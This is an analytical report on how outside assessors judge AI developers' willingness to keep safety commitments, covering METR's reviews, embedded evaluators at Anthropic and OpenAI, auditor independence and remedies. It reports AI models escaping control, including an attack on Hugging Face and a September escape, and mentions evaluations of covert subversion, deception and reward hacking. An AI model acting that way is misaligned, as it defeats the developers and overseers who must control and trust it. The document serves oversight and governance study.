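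## What an assessor needs from inside the company

Outsiders could not settle several of these cases because only the companies had the evidence. They could not tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was otherwise ready to sell, how much computing power OpenAI owed its superalignment team, or whether pressure had affected Anthropic's threshold decisions. To judge whether a company is willing to keep its commitments, an assessor has to find out how the people in charge make decisions. More thorough testing of the models would not have helped, because tests measure what a model can do.

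### Records that bear on willingness

The most useful documents are probably the minutes, memos and messages from past decisions in which safety conflicted with revenue. They show when someone first raised a concern, what leaders thought a delay would cost, and why they decided as they did. OpenAI's records on GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might show whether safety or product quality weighed more in the decision to shelve it. Records from before the company agreed to give access are more trustworthy, because people write minutes differently when they expect an outsider to read them.

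An assessor also needs to know who can stop a release. A policy may give an officer that power, but the assessor should find out who can overrule the officer and whether the officer's pay depends on the launch. It would help to ask about every occasion in the past two years when someone tried to stop or delay a model. If nobody has tried, the power is untested. If someone tried and failed, the assessor should ask what happened to that person afterwards.

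Sales forecasts and early launch calendars would help the assessor estimate what a delay cost. Schedules also show whether a company leaves time to act on bad test results. If the last danger tests finish on a Thursday and the launch is the following Monday, with customers already promised access, the company has no time to act, and stopping will be more expensive than if it had allowed a month. An assessor can notice this before the commitment is triggered, when a forecast is still useful.

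Drafts of a threshold decision would help an assessor detect the pressure that Karnofsky described. Suppose the company writes in the first draft that testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, then two weeks later puts the model below the threshold in the final version. If the testers ran a better experiment in between, the change is reasonable. If the only new document is an estimate of what a delay would cost, the assessor has evidence that cost may have influenced the decision, which no published report would contain.

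Incident logs show how often things go wrong and how the company responds when outsiders aren't watching. Outsiders hear about only some incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those 80 may range from trivial to serious. With the log, an assessor could see how serious each incident was, how long senior management took to hear of it, and whether work continued in the meantime.

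Finally, the assessor needs to choose which staff to interview, and to interview them without a manager present. Suppose 12 of the 200 people who worked on a model know that the team skipped an important test. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 200 at random has about a 73% chance of interviewing at least one of the 12. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero without asking anyone to lie. It may do so by accident, by nominating senior people who don't know about the skipped test.

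An assessor still needs to check what employees say against records. In a METR investigation of Anthropic, described below, staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since someone can write code much faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But an assessor who had only the interviews could easily have overestimated how much faster the models were improving.

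### From short tests to unredacted reports

Outsiders have mostly not had access to records of this kind. The next level of access above public documents is a short test of a model before release. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups examined GPT-5 for capabilities including long independent work, deception and hacking. Such tests can help establish whether a model has reached a danger threshold, but they provide no evidence of what the company would do if it had.

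At the next level, an assessor reviews a *risk report*, the developer's written argument that the danger from its models is acceptably low, including the parts withheld from the public. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. For the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. It also had drafts of the report with and without *redactions* (passages the developer removes before publication), so it could judge whether the redactions would mislead a reader.

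In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR published the review nine days after Anthropic shared the version METR examined.

The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* anticipated changes to the report. According to that review, METR had put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and seen a draft internal review. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal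 tests and a staff survey, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

An assessor can learn a little from such an exchange about a company's willingness to keep its commitments. Anthropic gave a reviewer enough material to find fault with its argument, and the reviewer published the criticism. That is a good sign, but a company gives up far less by revising a report than by delaying a launch.

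METR also tried a broader version with four companies. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Every assessor could include such a statement, so that readers know whether they have seen the main evidence, without revealing any secrets.

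An assessor needs enough time to study the right material, as well as access to it. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

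### Eleven weeks on one threshold

METR's longest investigation of Anthropic concerned a trigger. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only once a model is "highly capable", or able to double the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe that its models had reached this point. It invited METR to examine the claim and gave it 11 weeks, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.)

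Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trains them, computing figures for different kinds of work, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff, whose agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of this access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

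METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but with considerable uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

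If she is right, a trigger was met without Anthropic declaring it. But METR described the situation in October, so Anthropic could have been right in August. The policy also uses 2018–2024 as its baseline, while METR's estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already improving faster in the second period, doubling that period's rate goes further than the policy requires. In July Anthropic added a clause under which steady progress does not count, but the clause does little to support its position if the measured pace has itself doubled.

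Anthropic did not concede the point, though Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Until that analysis appears, a forecaster should treat the trigger as disputed.

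METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it, and for the public version it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to describe its access, acknowledge the redactions and tell readers which findings depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too, which would increase the danger.

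His argument is reasonable, since a developer worried about the pace of progress has good reason not to publish instructions for doubling it. But a developer that cared only about its lead over competitors would have made the same redactions, so they are not evidence of Anthropic's motives. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR on the most important question in the report.

The investigation examined whether Anthropic's commitments had come due, not whether the company would keep them. To assess whether it would, METR would have needed to be inside the company, following its next decision as it was made.

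### METR's team at Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a plan to slow the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

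The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customers' data, legally privileged communications, and details of the models' architecture.

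Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but it said it would generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the question justified it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that an information barrier within METR also prevents colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

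This caution has some basis, because an outside body with access to several companies is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it used for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Of the three exceptions, the one for legal privilege could make willingness hardest to judge. A company will probably consult its lawyers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether to amend its safety policy, especially if it expects a lawsuit. The assessor might then see the tests and the final decision but not the discussion in between. A practical remedy would be for staff to record the business and safety reasons for a decision in a separate document that leaves out the legal advice.

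METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are stronger than the terms for the November report, which let Anthropic redact anything. But if the categories include computing and training data, which Anthropic describes as commercially sensitive, the company could remove much the same evidence again.

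The word "practices" allows METR to write about how Anthropic reaches its decisions as well as what its models can do. If an employee casually mentions that a launch date has moved, an embedded evaluator can immediately ask why, while an outside reviewer might never learn that the date changed.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

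- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- At the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. For now, Anthropic can prevent SecureBio from publishing. A favourable review from the lowest tier is therefore weaker evidence than an equally thorough favourable review from METR, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one.

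The terms improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

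Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process developed over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He was commenting from outside the day after the announcement, but the six days of the Hugging Face investigation suggest his concern is reasonable. Bank examiners also have legal authority. A team of six could still follow one launch decision closely from start to finish, which would reveal more about willingness to honour commitments than a quick look at every department.

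### OpenAI's pilot

On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. Each agreement has different terms.

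Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer: that training did not reward it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, monitoring records and access to researchers who can explain them. The assessment follows a design Apollo proposed in September, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

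Transluce will spend six weeks, beginning in early December, examining whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and will show them transcripts, some internal tests and a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use.

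OpenAI intends to have METR assess misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR's published proposal. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for those researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

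The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
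| Contact with staff | Employees may talk as they would to a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI approves the researchers |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Material whose release is infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, if it declines a request |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
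| If they disagree | METR may publicly criticise redactions | Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Transluce may appeal to executives and a board committee |

The rules on talking to staff are particularly restrictive at Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning would therefore have to let those managers know about the conversation. Few people would do that, and employees with more to report might be even less willing.

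Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer says that managers set a launch date before the safety tests had begun. If Apollo finds the schedule, it can report this, subject to redaction. If it doesn't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

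This rule has some advantages. Employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and a company that signs a false statement takes a bigger risk than one whose employee misremembers a date. But OpenAI decides whether to sign, and readers cannot tell whether it refused because the story was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Readers would learn more if OpenAI had to confirm a statement, deny it or say that it did not know.

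The terms bar Transluce from publishing anything about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. An unreleased research model caused the September escape, so the published report could leave out the kind of model that led OpenAI to stop work. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so people with formal authority will know what Transluce found, and a later investigator could ask what they did about it.

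Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee, or straight to the committee. It can also request more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. For example, if OpenAI grants requests for more test data but refuses requests for the record of a launch decision, a forecaster could infer that it is more comfortable with outsiders studying its models than with outsiders studying its management.

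All four organisations are examining models and the safeguards around them. None has the task of finding out who can stop a release or how OpenAI weighs a delay against lost revenue. Some of the material will still be relevant to these questions. Apollo is to receive records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which may show how quickly staff responded to a warning. But even if the pilot goes perfectly, OpenAI's willingness to accept a large loss could remain almost as uncertain as before.

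Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. An assessor can check whether findings influenced decisions by looking for changes to a training plan or launch date after management received them.

### The pilot and Altman's pledge

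Critics quickly compared these terms with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. An ordinary employee can do both. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could approve team members, choose whom some of them spoke to and give each organisation different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

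Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its view is more persuasive than any outside complaint because it negotiated the terms. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he too concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The pilot may well count towards the accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI may have cited the weaker promise to retreat from the stronger one, or simply because it was the one the government was following.

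OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI had plenty to draw on, even though the industry has not agreed on a standard for embedded work. Apollo published its principles in September and METR its proposals in October. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic announce broader terms a month earlier. If a close competitor can give six outsiders roughly the same access as its own risk team, the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI could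 not do something similar. Differences in security might explain it, particularly after two escapes in three months, but OpenAI did not give NPR that reason.

So far, OpenAI has not delivered the access that Altman described, but an assessor would need the exact wording of the pledge, including any deadline, before classing it as broken. OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If the later agreement lets evaluators choose whom to interview and read internal messages, the pilot will look like a cautious first step. If the same limits remain after the companies have had time to learn from the pilot, it will be much harder to attribute those limits to inexperience.

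The embedded teams have not yet produced evidence. McCandlish explained that METR's November report on Anthropic came from a separate project that began well before the embedded arrangement, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes nothing attributed to the embedded team. Transluce's six weeks will end in January 2027. Apollo has promised two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detection. For estimating a developer's willingness to honour costly commitments, the reports' sections on what the evaluators asked to see but could not may be as useful as their findings about the models.

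## Who pays the assessor and who controls the report

Even an evaluator with excellent access may have reasons to go easy on a company. It may want the company to hire it again, or it may need the company's permission to publish. Anyone deciding how far to trust an assessor can apply four tests of independence:

- Selection: who chooses the assessor?
- Payment: who pays for the work?
- Access: who can end the assessor's access or cut it short?
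- Publication: who approves the report before others read it?

An assessor passes each test if the answer is someone other than the company under assessment. A journalist working from leaked documents usually passes all four tests, although the leaker may have chosen the documents. An auditor can pass the publication test and still write what the client wants, because the client decides whether to rehire the auditor next year. Economists studied pollution auditors in this position in the Indian state of Gujarat.

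### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and sent a report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory had no formal veto over the report, but it chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement for two years, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

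Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They randomly put about half of these under new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits *backchecks*.
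- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors probably skipped some of the readings. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers backcheck some of these factories too, without telling the auditors.

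The auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. These auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

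The study's figures also give a rough upper bound on the share of clean readings that were correct. Under the old system, backchecks found 55.7% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 84.5%. Even if auditors never failed a compliant factory by mistake, at most 66% of their clean readings were correct (55.7 / 84.5). A regulator who knew only the overall compliance rate would already have put the chance of compliance at 56%, so the audit added little. Under the new rules, backchecks found about 61.5% within the limit and auditors reported about 66.9%, so up to 92% of clean readings could have been correct.

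About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the group under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The factories had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad audit has less reason to change its behaviour.

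Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If a factory still chooses its auditor, backchecks do little, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can quietly pay an assigned auditor to falsify them. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. An important difference in AI assessment is that nobody can measure a board's willingness to shelve a product the way an engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure its emissions again.

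### Credit ratings and the defence from reputation

Large credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. The company or government that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called *issuer pays*, and an issuer that dislikes its rating can hire a different agency for its next bond.

Strobl and Xia studied this in 2011 by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the gap between the two ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences in the companies' finances can't explain the gap. Differences in the agencies' methods alone wouldn't explain why it grew with the amount of business at stake. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat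 because Strobl and Xia didn't randomly assign the amount of business.

The agencies usually argue that they have to be honest to protect their reputations. Investors would ignore an agency whose highly rated bonds kept defaulting, and issuers would then have no reason to pay for its ratings. This argument is serious, and it is stronger for bonds than for factory emissions because investors eventually see which bonds default. But a reputation for leniency can also win an assessor business if the people who choose it want leniency, as the factories in Gujarat did. Strobl and Xia's result suggests that the agencies' concern for their reputations did not fully offset their desire for business.

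Reputation may be a weaker check on AI evaluators than on rating agencies. An agency rates thousands of bonds, and a fair number default, which tests its ratings. An evaluator who vouches for a developer's willingness to pause may wait years for a single case that tests this judgement, and by then the developer may have amended the promise. Reputation works better for claims that others can check soon, such as a claim that a safeguard blocks a known attack.

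### Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

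Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its work directly. It said it did so because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

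Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants sell. When NPR asked Accenture about the evaluation deal, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention this potential conflict.

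On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. Accenture does not meet one of their minimum conditions, which is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies.

Anthropic's explanation for paying is reasonable, since waiting for a public fund might have left it without an evaluator for years. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a commercial partner when it could have paid a firm that sells nothing with it. Anthropic pointed to Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, but that is much more useful for testing products than for judging whether Anthropic would give up revenue.

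Two facts reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic. The evaluation partnership is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so each company can work with others. In 2025, Accenture also announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before a similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Losing one developer as a client would therefore hurt Accenture less, but it would still profit from the growth of the industry it evaluates.

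Separating Faculty's evaluators from Accenture's sales staff might help. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one rating agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business. At Accenture, a useful separation would prevent anyone responsible for selling Claude from influencing the evaluators' pay, promotion or conclusions.

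### METR

METR passes the payment test more easily. It relies mainly on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

METR accepts free use of developers' models, which would otherwise be a significant expense. In a report quoted by NPR, it disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that offends a developer might lose both. METR has still published unwelcome conclusions. It criticised Anthropic's February risk report and found in November that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But these cases don't show how METR would behave if a developer threatened to shut it out.

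The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its personal ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also developed an early version of the approach behind frontier safety frameworks, which gives it useful expertise but may make it harder for METR to conclude that such frameworks don't work. Readers can partly allow for this by giving more weight to METR's measurements than to its views on whether frameworks are a good idea.

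METR's confidentiality rules also limit what forecasters can learn from it. Under the policy in force in February 2026, METR told staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and warned them about forecasting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. Developers would probably not admit evaluators without such rules. But the people best placed to estimate whether a company will keep a promise may be unable to share that estimate, so outsiders should not take their silence as reassurance.

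### Goodfire and the Future of Life Institute

Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, has financial links to two rival developers. Anthropic joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation that February. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. These details come from a report by The Information, which IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises in Chinese.

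Anthropic's stake was only $1 million, according to the same report, so it probably gives Goodfire little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Goodfire's wish to keep developers as customers matters more. Goodfire may still find faults that other assessors miss, and a customer that wants to fix its models has good reason to want honest results, though it may not want them published.

No developer commissions the Future of Life Institute's index or approves its grades, but the institute depends on companies for some of its information. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI named the outside groups that had tested its o3 model. A company that dislikes its grade can stop replying, but it can't prevent the institute from publishing the next edition.

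The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and low grades help its case. The four tests do not detect this kind of bias, because they only measure independence from the company under assessment. An assessor's findings are more convincing when they go against its interests, as when a campaigner for stricter limits praises a developer or an evaluator paid by the developer criticises it.

The table applies the four tests to these assessors and to the two systems in Gujarat.

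| Assessor | Selection | Payment | Who can end access | Approval of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory, by hiring someone else | None needed |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Random draw | Central pool | Not the factory | None needed |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standard when announced |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, plus free model use | Anthropic | No veto; redactions in agreed categories |
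| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Investors and customers, including developers | OpenAI | OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Future of Life Institute's index | The institute | The institute | Companies can ignore the survey | None needed |

Each of the three evaluators working inside a developer fails the access test. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required companies to use outside evaluators. A developer could therefore let an arrangement lapse or give an evaluator too little time. SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. It had already reduced the scope of the work. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

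A developer can also remove the staff who help an evaluator. According to NPR, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have dismissed them for unrelated reasons, but an evaluator who loses the person who knew where the records were may lose weeks of a short assignment.

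### Remedies

The best evidence is for combining pooled funding, random assignment and backchecks. If every developer paid into a pool, no single developer could withhold an evaluator's fee. But the pool would do little if developers still picked their own evaluators, because evaluators would compete to be preferred. The pool would also have to pay evaluators enough to do the work. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements without an increase.

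Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. Choosing randomly among four evaluators would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one, but all four might need that developer's goodwill for other work. Developers may also object, with some justification, to giving a randomly chosen organisation access to their secrets. As a compromise, an outside body could approve a list of evaluators that meet security requirements and then choose from it without consulting the company.

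A second team could backcheck an AI evaluator's work by repeating a sample of its tests, reading the unredacted evidence or interviewing different staff. If the evaluator had softened five findings and the second team independently re-examined each finding with a probability of 20%, the chance of it re-examining at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. That would be a strong deterrent if the second team could recognise the softening. Backchecks would work well for test results but less well for judgements about a developer's willingness to honour its commitments, because two honest assessors can disagree about that.

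Duflo and colleagues also present non-randomised evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year further improved reporting. Copying this for AI would be risky where nobody knows the right answer, because a bonus for agreeing with the second team could encourage each team to give the answer it expects from the other.

Licensing alone has a poor record. Gujarat's auditors needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still falsified readings. Licensing might be useful when combined with backchecks, because an assessor risks losing the licence only if someone can discover that a report is false.

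Cooling-off periods would make staff wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer it had assessed. The Gujarat experiment did not test them. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company next year may not want to embarrass it now. But the field is small, and a two-year ban could discourage experienced people from becoming evaluators. A shorter ban on joining a company after assessing it would discourage fewer people, ideally paired with a rule that evaluators disclose any job talks held during the assessment.

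## How outsiders judge whether governments will act at a political cost

Lenders, diplomats and intelligence services have spent decades judging whether governments will keep promises that hurt them politically at home. A government may have to cut pensions to repay foreign creditors, or anger its army to give up a weapons programme, and outsiders can rarely force it to do either. Assessors use different methods for promises to repay debt, reform an economy, cut emissions and limit weapons. Only the debt forecasts have a long published record of how they turned out.

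### Sovereign debt

A government that sells bonds promises to pay interest and return the money on fixed dates. If it doesn't pay, its creditors have little legal redress, so governments sometimes default on debts they could afford. Credit-rating agencies therefore try to judge a government's willingness to pay as well as its ability. *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019), from S&P Global Ratings, one of the three largest agencies, summarises the method the agency published in December 2017.

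Analysts score the country from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest) in five areas: its institutions, economy, financial position with the rest of the world, public finances and monetary policy. They average the first two scores into one profile and the other three into another. A grid converts the two profiles into an indicative rating, and the final rating is usually within one notch of it. Ratings run from AAA down to CCC and CC, and BBB- or higher is investment grade.

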